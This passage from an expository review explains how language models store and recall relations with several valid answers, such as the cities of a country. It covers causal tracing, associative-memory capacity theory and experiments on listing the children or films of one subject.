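# How language models represent relations with many valid answers

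## One-to-many relations and the standard account of factual recall

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, usually one word or piece of a word at a time. It also learns facts in the process, and researchers have studied where in the network those facts are stored and how they reach the output. Most of these researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: France (subject), has capital (relation), Paris (object). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the missing object in a sentence such as "Dante was born in …".

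A subject and relation can have one correct object or many. France, for example, has one capital but many cities. Research on factual recall has dealt mostly with single answers, and the account it produced describes how a model gets from "France" to "Paris". It is much less clear whether this account also explains how a model recalls the cities of France.

### Kinds of relation

Relations fall into four kinds, according to how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects can share an object.

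| Kind | Example | Objects per subject | Subjects per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | France has the capital Paris | one | one |
| Many-to-one | Lyon lies in the country France | one | many |
| One-to-many | France has the city Lyon | many | one |
| Many-to-many | Germany shares a border with Poland | many | many |

Many-to-one and one-to-many relations can hold between the same pairs of things. "Lyon lies in France" and "France has the city Lyon" state the same fact, but they are different problems for a model that predicts text from left to right, because only one country correctly completes the first sentence, while many cities correctly complete the second.

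A prompt for the country a city is in has one right answer. The model has to map different inputs (Lyon, Marseille, Lille) to the same output, and it can put nearly all its probability on "France" every time. A prompt for a city in a given country has many right answers, so the model must spread its probability over them. If the user wants a list, the model must also put the cities in some order, avoid repeats and stop at the right point.

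A model that can recall a relation in one direction may not be able to recall it in reverse. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) rewrote individual facts in a model's weights and found that each edit worked in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" left "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so altering both took two edits. A model could therefore answer "France" for every French city and still name few of those cities when the prompt starts from France.

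### From prompt to prediction

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). Here that gives five tokens, one per word. Each token becomes a vector of *h* numbers, and each position in the prompt then carries its own vector up through the layers of the network. Leaving out some details, the vector *x* at position *i* after layer *l* is

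x(i, l) = x(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where *a* is the output of the attention layer and *m* the output of the MLP layer. Every layer adds to what is already there. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mix of what they hold. In "The capital of France", information can therefore move from "The capital of" to "France", but not in the other direction. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Since it has no access to other tokens, anything new it adds must come from its own weights, which made it an obvious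 place to look for stored facts.

The hidden state at the last position, "is", determines the next token. The model multiplies this state by the output matrix *W*, which has *d* rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and *h* columns:

z = Wx

p(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σ exp(z(i)), summing over all *d* tokens

The scores *z* are the logits, and the second formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If "Paris" has the highest logit, it is the model's top prediction. Because the probabilities add up to one, if a prompt has *k* correct answers and the model scores them equally, each can have a probability of at most 1/*k*. A low probability for "Lyon" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact.

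### Three methods for looking inside

Early decoding, also known as the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate vector by the output matrix as if the model had stopped there. Applied to a hidden state, it ranks tokens by how strongly the state supports them. Researchers can also apply it to the output of a single attention or MLP layer, interpreting a positive logit for "Paris" as promotion of that token and a negative one as suppression. The reading is approximate, particularly in early layers, and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) includes this caution about its own results.

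Early decoding shows what a vector resembles. It cannot show whether the model depends on that vector, so Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, they record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's tokens, so that the model loses track of which subject the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one hidden state back to its clean value.

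The indirect effect of a hidden state is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer above its value in the corrupted run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding noise to the subject cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Researchers often restore a block of neighbouring layers, ten in this example, so the method usually identifies a region rather than a single layer.

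Attention knockout, from Geva and colleagues, zeroes the attention from one position to chosen tokens and measures how far the answer's probability falls. It is used to find when information moves between positions, whereas causal tracing is used to find where information is. Blocking attention at one layer can miss information that moved earlier, so Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time (nine in GPT-2, five in the larger GPT-J).

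### The three-step account

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They therefore proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

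Geva and colleagues then broke this down into three steps, using about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J that the model answered correctly. For "The capital of France is", the steps would be as follows.

**Enrichment of the subject.** At the token "France", early MLP layers add information associated with France to the hidden state, and words such as "Paris" or "French" can then be decoded from it. Geva and colleagues measured this by decoding the top 50 tokens from each subject's hidden state and counting how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. In the later layers, nearly half did. Switching off the early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

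The measure is loose. The state for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, decoded to "Indonesia" but also to "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So a state for France that decodes to "Lyon" and "Marseille" would show an association with those words, but not that the model represents them as objects of the relation "has city".

Information from "The capital of" reaches the last position before information from the subject does. Blocking attention from the last position to the non-subject tokens cut the answer's probability by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject cut it by up to 60%, but at later layers.

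**Extraction of the object.** Attention heads in the upper layers then bring "Paris" from the subject to the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update whose top token was the final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads do more than copy the right answer, because it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state. For many relations, a fitted affine map called the linear relational embedding can approximate the whole computation from subject to object.

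Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, objected that a correct answer need not come from recall, since a model can guess that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. They went through 1,209 samples behind the earlier work and judged that 510 probably relied on such shortcuts, while 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. When they separated the cases, true recall still depended on mid-layer MLPs, while guesses and shortcuts depended more on late MLP layers at the last position. The standard account therefore holds for true recall, but fewer of the original samples are clear examples of it. The mechanism also varies with the architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than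 MLP layers at the subject's last token.

### The 2026 revision

The larger correction came from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, ACL 2026). They examined which layers a given fact needs, using 2,000 single-token facts for each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

They first froze the subject. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took the hidden states of the name at one layer and fed them unchanged to every later layer. The earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the answer "German" averaged 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, which agrees with the older finding that enrichment finishes early.

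Next, they looked for layers that the subject could skip. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Merkel and gave the skipped layers the activations from that run. If the answer stayed "German" instead of changing to "English", the model did not need those layers to recall the fact. They searched by always taking the longest possible jump, and found a minimal path, which is a set of layers, none of which can be removed.

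These paths contained 5.9 layers on average in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen (counting the token embedding as one), so most facts involved more than one layer. Of Qwen's paths, 78.6% skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% of LLaMA's, so the "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better. When the search continued into deeper layers, it found a different working path for 80.1% of LLaMA's facts and 82.7% of Qwen's. These paths were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen.

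In another test of the idea of a single enriched state, Hochman and colleagues gave the upper layers the subject's finished state and took everything before it from the other person's run. LLaMA then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. For those facts, the last position must also draw on earlier states of the subject.

These results still fit the rough order of events in which the subject's representation builds up early and later layers use it, but they contradict the idea that each fact is stored in one place. This may explain why, as Hase and colleagues observed, the layers that causal tracing picks out are often not the best ones to edit. An edit can work at any stage that the computation has to pass through. However, Hochman and colleagues showed only that the alternative paths work when an experimenter forces the model to use them. They do not know whether the model uses these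 paths in ordinary operation, and they allow that the paths may be left over from training.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that the parameters a model uses to recall a fact also depend on the form of the question. They searched for small groups of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needs to recall one fact in one format, such as an open question or a multiple-choice item. For official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing such a group cut performance on the target by 29–89%. Performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

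These results suggest that a fact with many objects is harder to locate in a model. Recalling Lyon may depend on different layers than recalling Marseille, so a method that inspects one layer with one kind of prompt could detect Lyon and miss Marseille. This is an inference, since both teams used facts with a single answer.

### Why facts with several answers were left out

The habit of checking only whether a model's top prediction matches one expected answer goes back to LAMA, a benchmark built by Petroni and colleagues. BERT-large, a Google model that fills in blanks, was right on 74.5% of one-to-one facts, 34.2% of many-to-one facts and 24.3% of many-to-many facts. The drop is weak evidence that the model has difficulty with relations that have several answers, because the one-to-one figure rests on only two relations and the model also did badly on many-to-one facts, which have one answer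 each.

When Petroni and colleagues tested one valid object in LAMA, they removed the other known valid objects from the ranking so that these could not lower its rank. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, nevertheless describe LAMA as treating "Poland" as the correct answer for a country that borders Germany and marking "Denmark" wrong. Because LAMA tests each object separately, its score doesn't show whether Poland and Denmark rank high together. BEAR, their proposed replacement, avoids the problem by including only questions with a single correct answer.

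Work on consistency further narrowed the range of relations studied. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models give the same answer when a question is rephrased. They measured consistency on 31 many-to-one relations and excluded seven many-to-many relations, because two different answers contradict each other only if there is one right answer. Meng and colleagues based their CounterFact dataset on these prompts. CounterFact has 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects, about 27 subjects per object, and each record has one correct object. Geva and colleagues and Hochman and colleagues both took their prompts from CounterFact. The standard account therefore rests largely on relations in which many subjects share one object, as many cities share one country.

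The choice of relations with a single right answer is also practical, because causal tracing and attention knockout both track the probability of one token. For these relations, a fall in that probability means the intervention has damaged recall. But when many answers are right, "Lyon" can lose probability simply because "Marseille" has gained it.

Elhelo and colleagues continued this practice in a June 2026 paper. One of their five relations was a country's official language, and they filtered out countries with more than one, such as Switzerland. For another, the instrument a person plays, they scored the first token of one correct answer. *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum, 2023) had treated both relations as having several objects, and criticised earlier prompting methods for assuming one correct object and scoring only the top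 rank. A 2022 competition on building knowledge bases from language models, described in *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Santamaría and colleagues, 2022), had also included questions with several valid answers or none. These efforts examined what models output, and there is far less work on the internal mechanism. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) traced how two models list three answers and described the task as comparatively unexplored.

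### Three questions about a set

*Do the weights store each object?* For the cities of France, storing each object means that the model can get from France to Lyon by recall, without guessing from a French-sounding name. A correct answer to "Lyon is a city in" is weak evidence of this, because recall from Lyon to France can be separate from recall from France to Lyon. Given the results of Elhelo and colleagues, evidence of storage from one form of question also may not hold for another.

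*Are several objects active at the same moment?* Answering this requires evidence from a single answer step, such as raised logits for Lyon, Marseille and Lille just before the model writes its first city. Storing several objects does not guarantee that they are active together, because a prompt can fail to bring up what the weights contain. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, related facts that it had recalled while reasoning. It did considerably better than with dummy material, which suggests that the model cannot retrieve some stored answers until something related primes them. Even a model that can retrieve every city might activate a different one at each answer step, and never two at once.

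Finding three strong candidate cities at the first answer step tells us little about whether the model can go on to name a thirtieth. To complete the list, it has to avoid repeating earlier answers, retrieve cities that were not active at the start, and stop at the right point. It can fail at any of these even if its weights store every correct answer. A complete list also does not prove that the cities were ever active together, because each name the model writes becomes part of the prompt and can help it retrieve the next.

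## Storing several objects for one subject in the weights

A single matrix can connect one subject to many objects. The simplest model of this is the associative memory, which dates from neural network research of the early 1970s. It stores pairs of vectors, a key and a value, in a matrix, so that multiplying the matrix by a key returns roughly the matching value. In factual recall, the key represents a subject and relation ("France has the city"), and the value is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

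Theorists have used this model to calculate how many facts a matrix of a given size can hold, usually assuming one right answer per key. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analyzed the case where each key has *k* right answers.

### Adding up facts in one matrix

Zucchet and colleagues analyse the *d*-by-*h* output matrix *W*. The rest of the model supplies it with hidden states, each standing for a context such as "France has the city". Suppose there are *n* contexts. Context *i* has a hidden state e(i), a vector of length one pointing in a random direction, and *k* right next tokens, all equally likely. The target scores z(i) are 1 − k/d for each right token and −k/d for every other token, so right tokens sit exactly 1 above wrong ones. The matrix that stores all *n* contexts is

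W = β Σ z(i) e(i)ᵀ, summing over all *n* contexts

where β sets the overall scale. Each z(i)e(i)ᵀ is an outer product, a table of *d* rows and *h* columns in which every entry is one number from z(i) times one number from e(i). Storing another context means adding another table on top of those already there. Researchers call this a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

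Multiplying the matrix by a hidden state gives

We(i) = β [ z(i) + Σ z(j) (e(j) · e(i)) ], summing over all other contexts *j*

The first term, the signal, is exactly the list of target scores. The second term is interference from everything else in the matrix. It would vanish if all the hidden states were perpendicular, but a space of *h* dimensions has room for only *h* perpendicular directions. Random directions overlap slightly, with a dot product that averages zero and has a variance of 1/*h*.

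For the score of "Lyon", the contexts that matter are the others in which "Lyon" is also a right answer. There are about nk/d of these, and each adds a variance of 1/h. The variance of the interference is therefore about

σ² ≈ nk / (hd)

as long as *k* is much smaller than *d*. Giving every context more right answers makes each token a right answer in more contexts, and so adds noise to its score everywhere.

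This example uses a hidden state of width h = 1,000, a vocabulary of d = 50,000 tokens and n = 1,000,000 contexts. The signal is 1 in every row of this table.

| Right answers per context (*k*) | Contexts in which a given token is right | Standard deviation of the interference | Largest interference on any wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.14 | about 0.6 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.28 | about 1.2 |
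| 25 | 500 | 0.71 | about 3 |

The right answers compete with nearly 50,000 wrong tokens, and the largest of that many random draws lies about four standard deviations above the average. With one answer per context, the right token still scores highest almost every time. With 25, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.71 against a signal of 1, and the matrix is badly overloaded. If the interference is roughly normal, fewer than one of the 25 top-scoring tokens would be a right answer on average.

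### The price of a set

Keeping the interference below the signal limits the number of contexts:

capacity ∝ hd/k

Multiplying both sides by *k* shows that the number of subject–object pairs, n × k, is proportional to the number of entries in the matrix, however the pairs are grouped. Twenty-five French cities take up about as much room as 25 unrelated facts. So the theory allows a matrix to store several objects for one subject.

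Here, a matrix stores a set of *k* tokens if it gives those tokens the *k* highest scores. Capacity is the largest number of contexts for which this always holds. Zucchet and colleagues also consider a stricter definition that requires the right tokens to have nearly equal probabilities. Capacity falls roughly as 1/k under both definitions.

Zucchet and colleagues use a counting argument to show that, up to logarithmic factors, no other way of filling the matrix avoids the Hebbian rule's 1/k drop in capacity. They compare the number of ways to assign a set of *k* tokens to each of *n* contexts with the number of different rankings of the vocabulary a matrix can produce, which is limited because the matrix has only hd adjustable entries. Once the possible assignments far outnumber the possible rankings, almost every randomly chosen assignment is impossible to store in any matrix of that size.

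They also trained matrices with Adam, a standard optimiser, using h = d = 128 and sets of one to 32 tokens. The trained matrices stored 7 to 15 times as many contexts as the Hebbian ones. The number of contexts they could store still fell as the set size *k* grew, but more slowly, in proportion to *k* to the power −0.77, compared with −0.97 for the Hebbian rule. A trained matrix held 1,028 contexts with four answers each, or 385 with sixteen, so it stored more context-answer pairs in total when the sets were larger (about 6,200, compared with 4,100).

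The counting argument suggests why capacity falls more slowly than *k* grows. Order within a set doesn't matter, so picking out 32 tokens from 128 takes only about 14 times as much information as picking out one. This matches the 14-fold drop in capacity between *k* = 1 and *k* = 32 implied by an exponent of −0.77. The reduction from ignoring order would be smaller with a realistic vocabulary, where a set of 25 tokens out of 50,000 carries about 20 times the information of a single token.

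### Earlier results for single answers

With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to a result that Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) had already proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. A square matrix of width *h* with random input and output vectors can store a number of facts proportional to *h*², up to logarithmic factors. An MLP layer has a similar capacity, proportional to its width times *h*. In both cases, storage grows with the number of parameters. The MLP result matters because the standard account of recall places facts in MLP layers, not in the output matrix. Nichani and colleagues set one-to-many relations aside in a footnote, using Paris and Toulouse as cities in France as their example.

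Even so, one of their constructions for single answers stores many objects under one subject. It is a one-layer, attention-only transformer whose weights map "France" to the sum of all its answers under any relation, such as its capital and its president. They map "capital" to the sum of all capitals. When the model adds the two results, only "Paris" gets a score from both. The same scheme seems to extend to "city", where every French city would get a score from both sums. However, the width of the vectors must grow with the number of answers in a sum.

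In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the exact limit for facts with a single answer. In a large h × h memory matrix, *n* facts fit if h² is above 2n log n and do not fit if it is below. The logarithm arises because the right answer's score must exceed the largest of *n* competing scores, which grows slowly as *n* increases. For h = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 facts. They conjecture a correction for matrices of finite size that raises this to about 67,000, or 15 matrix entries per fact.

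Overloading such a memory does not erase its facts all at once. Barnfield and colleagues also study when the right object ranks near the top, though not necessarily first, which they call listwise retrieval. By their formula, the same 1,000-by-1,000 matrix could hold about 123,000 facts and still keep nearly every right object within the top 1% of candidates. This analysis assumes one right object per subject, so it does not cover subjects with several. But it suggests that a test that accepts only the top prediction can miss objects that the weights still partly store.

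Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same limit by a different method and explained why training beats the Hebbian rule. Under the Hebbian rule, the scores of right answers vary widely, so some are far above their competitors and others are below. The best possible matrix raises each right answer's score just above the level its strongest competitor is likely to reach, so it wastes little capacity on facts whose right answers already win. This analysis also has one right answer per input. If something similar happens with sets, a well-trained model might score the right cities only slightly above the best wrong ones.

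### Learning from one answer at a time

Capacity is a limit on what a matrix could hold, and a model still has to learn the contents from text. Few texts list the cities of France. One text mentions Lyon where another mentions Nice, and each gives the model a single target token. After a text with "Lyon", training changes the score of every token *j* by

η (y(j) − p(j))

where η is the learning rate, p(j) is the probability the model gave to the token, and y(j) is 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for everything else. "Lyon" goes up and "Nice" goes down. The next text may do the reverse.

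These changes balance when the probability of each city equals the share of texts in which it appears, so contradictory examples don't in principle prevent a model from learning a set of answers.

They do slow learning down. Zucchet and colleagues analyse a single context in a memory with plenty of spare room, first assuming that the model sees the full set of right answers at every step. They measure error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. At the start, each right token should have a probability of 1/k and has almost none, so its score rises at a rate of about 1/k. After a training time *t*, the error is

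early in training: log(d/k) − t/k

late in training: about k/t

Early progress is therefore 25 times slower for a context with 25 answers than for a context with one. Later, the error shrinks at the same relative rate for every *k*, but at any time it is about *k* times as large as for a context with one answer.

Sampling one answer at a time adds a second cost. Even a model with perfect probabilities gets pushed off them by the next text, because "Lyon" has a target of 1 and a probability of 1/k. The error settles at a noise floor instead of falling to zero. At a learning rate of 1, the floor is

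(k − 1) / (4k)

This floor is zero for a single answer, 0.125 for two and 0.24 for 25, and it never exceeds 0.25. The second answer therefore adds at least as much as all later answers combined. The floor is proportional to the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.01 it is a hundredth of its value at a rate of 1.

The noise makes the scores of the right answers uneven. With 25 answers and a learning rate of 1, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is enough to make one city twice as probable as another just because of which texts came last. The effect is much smaller at realistic learning rates, so if a model gives Lyon a higher probability than Nice, the more likely reason is how often each city appears in its training data.

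Whatever the training method, a model also cannot learn an object that never appears in its training texts. If each text is equally likely to name any of 25 cities, it takes about 95 texts on average to cover them all, because the last few take a long time to turn up. For four cities, it takes about eight. In general, the number grows as *k* log *k* for *k* equally likely objects. Real cities are not equally likely, so covering them all takes even more texts. If a town appears in one of every 10,000 texts that name a French city, it takes 10,000 such texts on average for the town to appear once.

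Zucchet and colleagues then mixed contexts with one to 32 answers in the same training run. When the matrix had spare capacity, it learned every set of answers, though larger sets took longer. Near and beyond capacity, it still learned the contexts with few answers, but its error stayed high on those with many. A language model short of capacity might likewise learn every country's capital but only some of each country's cities. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained transformers, whose predictions get worse as the number of plausible next tokens grows.

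A model can also learn to use the relation before it learns to use the subject. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model passes through a stage in training when its predictions depend only on the relation. Asked for the capital of France, the model names a random country's capital. For a relation like "has city", a model at this stage would name plausible cities from any country, and a few would be French by chance.

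### Where real models depart from the theory

Real hidden states do not point in random directions, and those for France and Belgium are probably similar, which could increase interference between their cities. Similarity can also help, because a model can exploit what related contexts have in common. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model has more time to learn such shortcuts for sets, because memorising sets is slow. Their untested hypothesis is that networks memorise sequences with one continuation more readily than those with several. For French cities, the shortcut could be to favour French-sounding place names, much like the guesses Saynova and colleagues described.

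Learned vectors can also change where the facts are stored. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a small transformer learns vectors for subjects, and each subject's vector comes to hold a sum of that subject's attributes. The MLP layer then only selects the attribute that matches the relation. When Ravfogel and colleagues reset the subject vectors to fit an entirely new set of facts and left the MLP layer unchanged, the model answered correctly without further training, which would have been impossible if the MLP layer had stored the old facts.

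The construction by Ravfogel and colleagues has about as many parameters in total as the earlier ones, so learned vectors change where the facts are stored but don't remove the need for storage. It gives each subject one attribute per relation. A version that allowed several would presumably have to fit all of a country's cities into the country's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues note that in real models this structure might form in the middle layers, especially for names that span several tokens.

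The assumption that all answers are equally likely is easier to relax. Zucchet and colleagues replace *k* with an effective number of answers, the exponential of the distribution's entropy. If half of all texts named Paris and the rest were spread evenly over 24 other cities, the 25 cities would count as about ten. This makes it easier to predict the next word well, but not to list all the answers. A model can match the text almost perfectly while giving next to no probability to a small town that is also a correct answer.

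Finally, the theory covers one linear layer and answers of one token each, while real models combine many layers and names like "Clermont-Ferrand" take several tokens. The main reason to expect the dependence on *k* to carry over to real models is that the scaling with the number of parameters has held up across several architectures. The constants may not carry over, so the worked example above can't be used to estimate how many cities an actual model knows.

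### Teaching models small families and filmographies

For a long time, experiments on storage also avoided giving one subject several objects. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases: On Entity Representations, Storage Capacity, and Paraphrased Queries*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) trained models on facts from a knowledge base. When a subject had several objects, they kept only one, chosen at random.

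Nagasawa, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Store and Retrieve 1-to-N Relational Knowledge?*, studied subjects with several objects. They took parents with two to four children from Wikidata, an open knowledge base, and film directors with two to four films from IMDb, a film database. They used BART-base and T5-base, which are small by current standards. Both are encoder–decoder models, in which one network reads the whole question and another writes the answer.

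In their first experiment, each training example paired a subject with one object. For example, one might complete "Tom has a child named …" with "Emma", and another might complete the same prompt with "Lucas". This is like the case of Lyon and Nice, except that every object appeared equally often. Training continued until accuracy had not improved for more than 30 passes through the data.

They tested memory with beam search, which tracks several candidate answers at once and returns the most probable ones. For a parent with three children, they took the top three answers and counted how many were the parent's children. This is close to the theoretical definition of storage, which also compares the top *k* predictions with the set of correct answers. The test is fairly lenient because the model doesn't have to write a list, avoid repeats or decide when to stop.

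The models recovered nearly 90% of the objects. T5 did better than BART, possibly because it has about 1.5 times as many parameters. Both missed more objects as the sets grew. The data lists three children for the rapper Dr. Dre. T5 recovered all three, while BART recovered two and made up a third, "Young Hood Surgeon", by combining parts of real names.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation for the missing 10%. Nagasawa and colleagues varied the number of subjects from 100 to 3,000, and accuracy stayed roughly the same. If capacity were the limit, accuracy should have fallen as the number of facts grew. Even the largest dataset had at most 12,000 pairs, a small number for models with over 100 million parameters. Nagasawa and colleagues suspect the training set-up, in which one question has several different answers. The later theory partly supports this explanation, since it predicts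 slow and noisy learning from such data, but it also implies that the problem is a matter of degree.

The high score is also some evidence that the objects are available together, as well as stored. Beam search takes its candidates from one question, with no earlier answers in the prompt, so several children can fill the top places only if the model gives all of them a high probability in response to the same input. The test doesn't show whether the objects are active inside the model at the same moment, because each name has several tokens and the search follows each candidate to its end.

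### Training the same models to list

In the second experiment, the models also learned to write whole lists. For each set size, Nagasawa and colleagues trained them on the single facts of 3,000 subjects. For 30%, 60% or 90% of 2,400 of these subjects, they added training examples such as "Tom has children named …" with all the names as the answer. They tested the models on listing the objects of the other 600 subjects, for whom the training included no lists. A list counted as correct only if it included every object and nothing else.

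The table shows the results with the most list training (90%). The score in brackets is the one expected if the model recalled each object independently, at the rate implied by its two-object score.

| Relation and model | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and children, BART | 49.3% | 9.7% (35%) | 2.2% (24%) |
| Parent and children, T5 | 49.5% | 20.7% (35%) | 2.7% (25%) |
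| Director and films, BART | 44.2% | 26.3% (29%) | 11.3% (20%) |
| Director and films, T5 | 28.7% | 23.7% (15%) | 7.0% (8%) |

More list training helped T5 more than BART. Increasing it from 30% to 90% raised T5's score on pairs of children from 27.0% to 49.5%, but BART's only from 46.7% to 49.3%. For four children, neither model scored above 3%.

### Stored but not listable?

Part of the gap between nearly 90% recall of single objects and 2.2% for lists of four comes from the scoring. A list of four fails if any one name is wrong, so a model that recalled each name independently 90% of the time would get only 66% of the lists right. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the models had stored the children but could not list them.

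A longer list is harder to get entirely right even if each name is equally hard. BART lists both children of a parent 49.3% of the time. If each name is an independent success, its rate per name is the square root of 0.493, or about 0.70, and it should get all four names right 0.70⁴ of the time, or about 24%. The actual score is 2.2%, which corresponds to a rate of only 0.38 per name, so each name is harder to get right when the list is longer.

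Differences between subjects cannot explain this. If some parents were easy and others hard, the easy ones would supply most of the complete lists, and the score for four children would be above 24%, not below it. Weaker memory for larger sets could account for some of the shortfall, since Nagasawa and colleagues found more gaps in memory as sets grew. But a rate of 0.38 would be far below the nearly 90% they report overall.

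For films, by contrast, BART falls clearly short of the independent prediction only at four titles, while T5 is close to it at four and beats it at three. So a list of films may be hard mainly because each title is another chance to fail, while a list of children has some extra difficulty. One speculative explanation is that siblings are easier to confuse because they often share a surname. T5, for example, replaced one of Shimon Peres's three children with an invented "Leo Peres", but the main errors were of another kind.

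For pairs of children, most of BART's wrong lists contained a wrong name, and none was merely too short. For sets of four, 406 of its 587 wrong lists had names missing. The shift was similar for films, where 481 of BART's 531 wrong lists of four had names missing. A list can be short because the model failed to retrieve a name or because it stopped generating too early, and the independence calculation cannot distinguish these causes. Nagasawa and colleagues also planned to check whether different text-generation settings would reduce the errors, so part of the problem could lie outside the model's memory. For example, a cap on output length would cut off lists of four more often than lists of two.

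A more basic gap in the evidence is that the figure of nearly 90% comes from models trained only on single facts. Nagasawa and colleagues report no such figure for the models that learned to list. They trained those models on single facts and lists together because they had seen models forget single facts when list training came afterwards. Mixing the two may have prevented the forgetting, but without that figure we can't tell how much the listing models remembered about the 600 test subjects. The wording of the question also changed, from "has a child named" to "has children named", and Elhelo and colleagues found that recall of the same fact can depend on different parameters when the format changes.

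The experiment shows that a model can learn several objects for one subject from separate examples, and that a good score on single objects does not guarantee complete lists. It gives only weak evidence, mostly from the children relation, that a model can store objects it cannot list. A stronger test would ask one model about each subject twice, first for single objects and then for the full list, and count incomplete lists only for subjects where the model had recalled every object individually.

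There seems to be no such test, and no replication of the original experiment, for the decoder-only models now in general use, which read the prompt and write the answer with a single network. The nearest work is Yan and Jia's study of how pretrained decoder-only models list three answers. Those models learned their facts from ordinary text, so there is no record of which objects each one could have stored.

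## Reading objects from the subject's representation

Researchers can inspect a language model's hidden states even without a record of which French cities it has stored. On the standard account, the state at the token "France" already encodes much of the model's information about France before the model has to answer. If a single matrix can turn that state into high scores for Lyon, Marseille and Lille together, the state must encode all three at once. Most work on such matrices has looked for one object per subject, although the method was designed to handle several.

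### One matrix per relation

The idea is older than today's language models. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, represented each person in two family trees as a vector and each relation, such as "aunt", as a matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a person's vector should give a point close to the right relative's vector. They learned the vectors and matrices together from 112 facts about 24 people, with a training objective of giving equal probability to each right answer when there were several.

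One of the people, Colin, has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret. Multiplying the "aunt" matrix by Colin's vector gave a point 1.61 from Jennifer's vector and 1.65 from Margaret's. The next closest person's vector was 3.06 away. The system found both aunts even when the training data left out both facts.

A linear map can rank a whole set of answers at the top, but the ranking doesn't show where the set ends. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions*, added a learned radius for each relation. Everyone inside the radius counts as an answer, and if no one is inside it, the system answers "don't know". The system could then return exactly two uncles for Charlotte, although its training data didn't include the fact that Charles was one of them.

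Paccanaro and Hinton could shape the vectors to suit the matrices. In a trained language model the vectors already exist, and a matrix may or may not fit them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. They took *s*, the hidden state at the subject's last token after a chosen layer, and *o*, the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. Everything the model computes between the two is a complicated function, o = F(s). The linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces it with

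LRE(s) = βWᵣs + bᵣ

where Wᵣ is an *h*-by-*h* matrix for relation *r* (not the output matrix *W*), bᵣ is a vector and β is a number.

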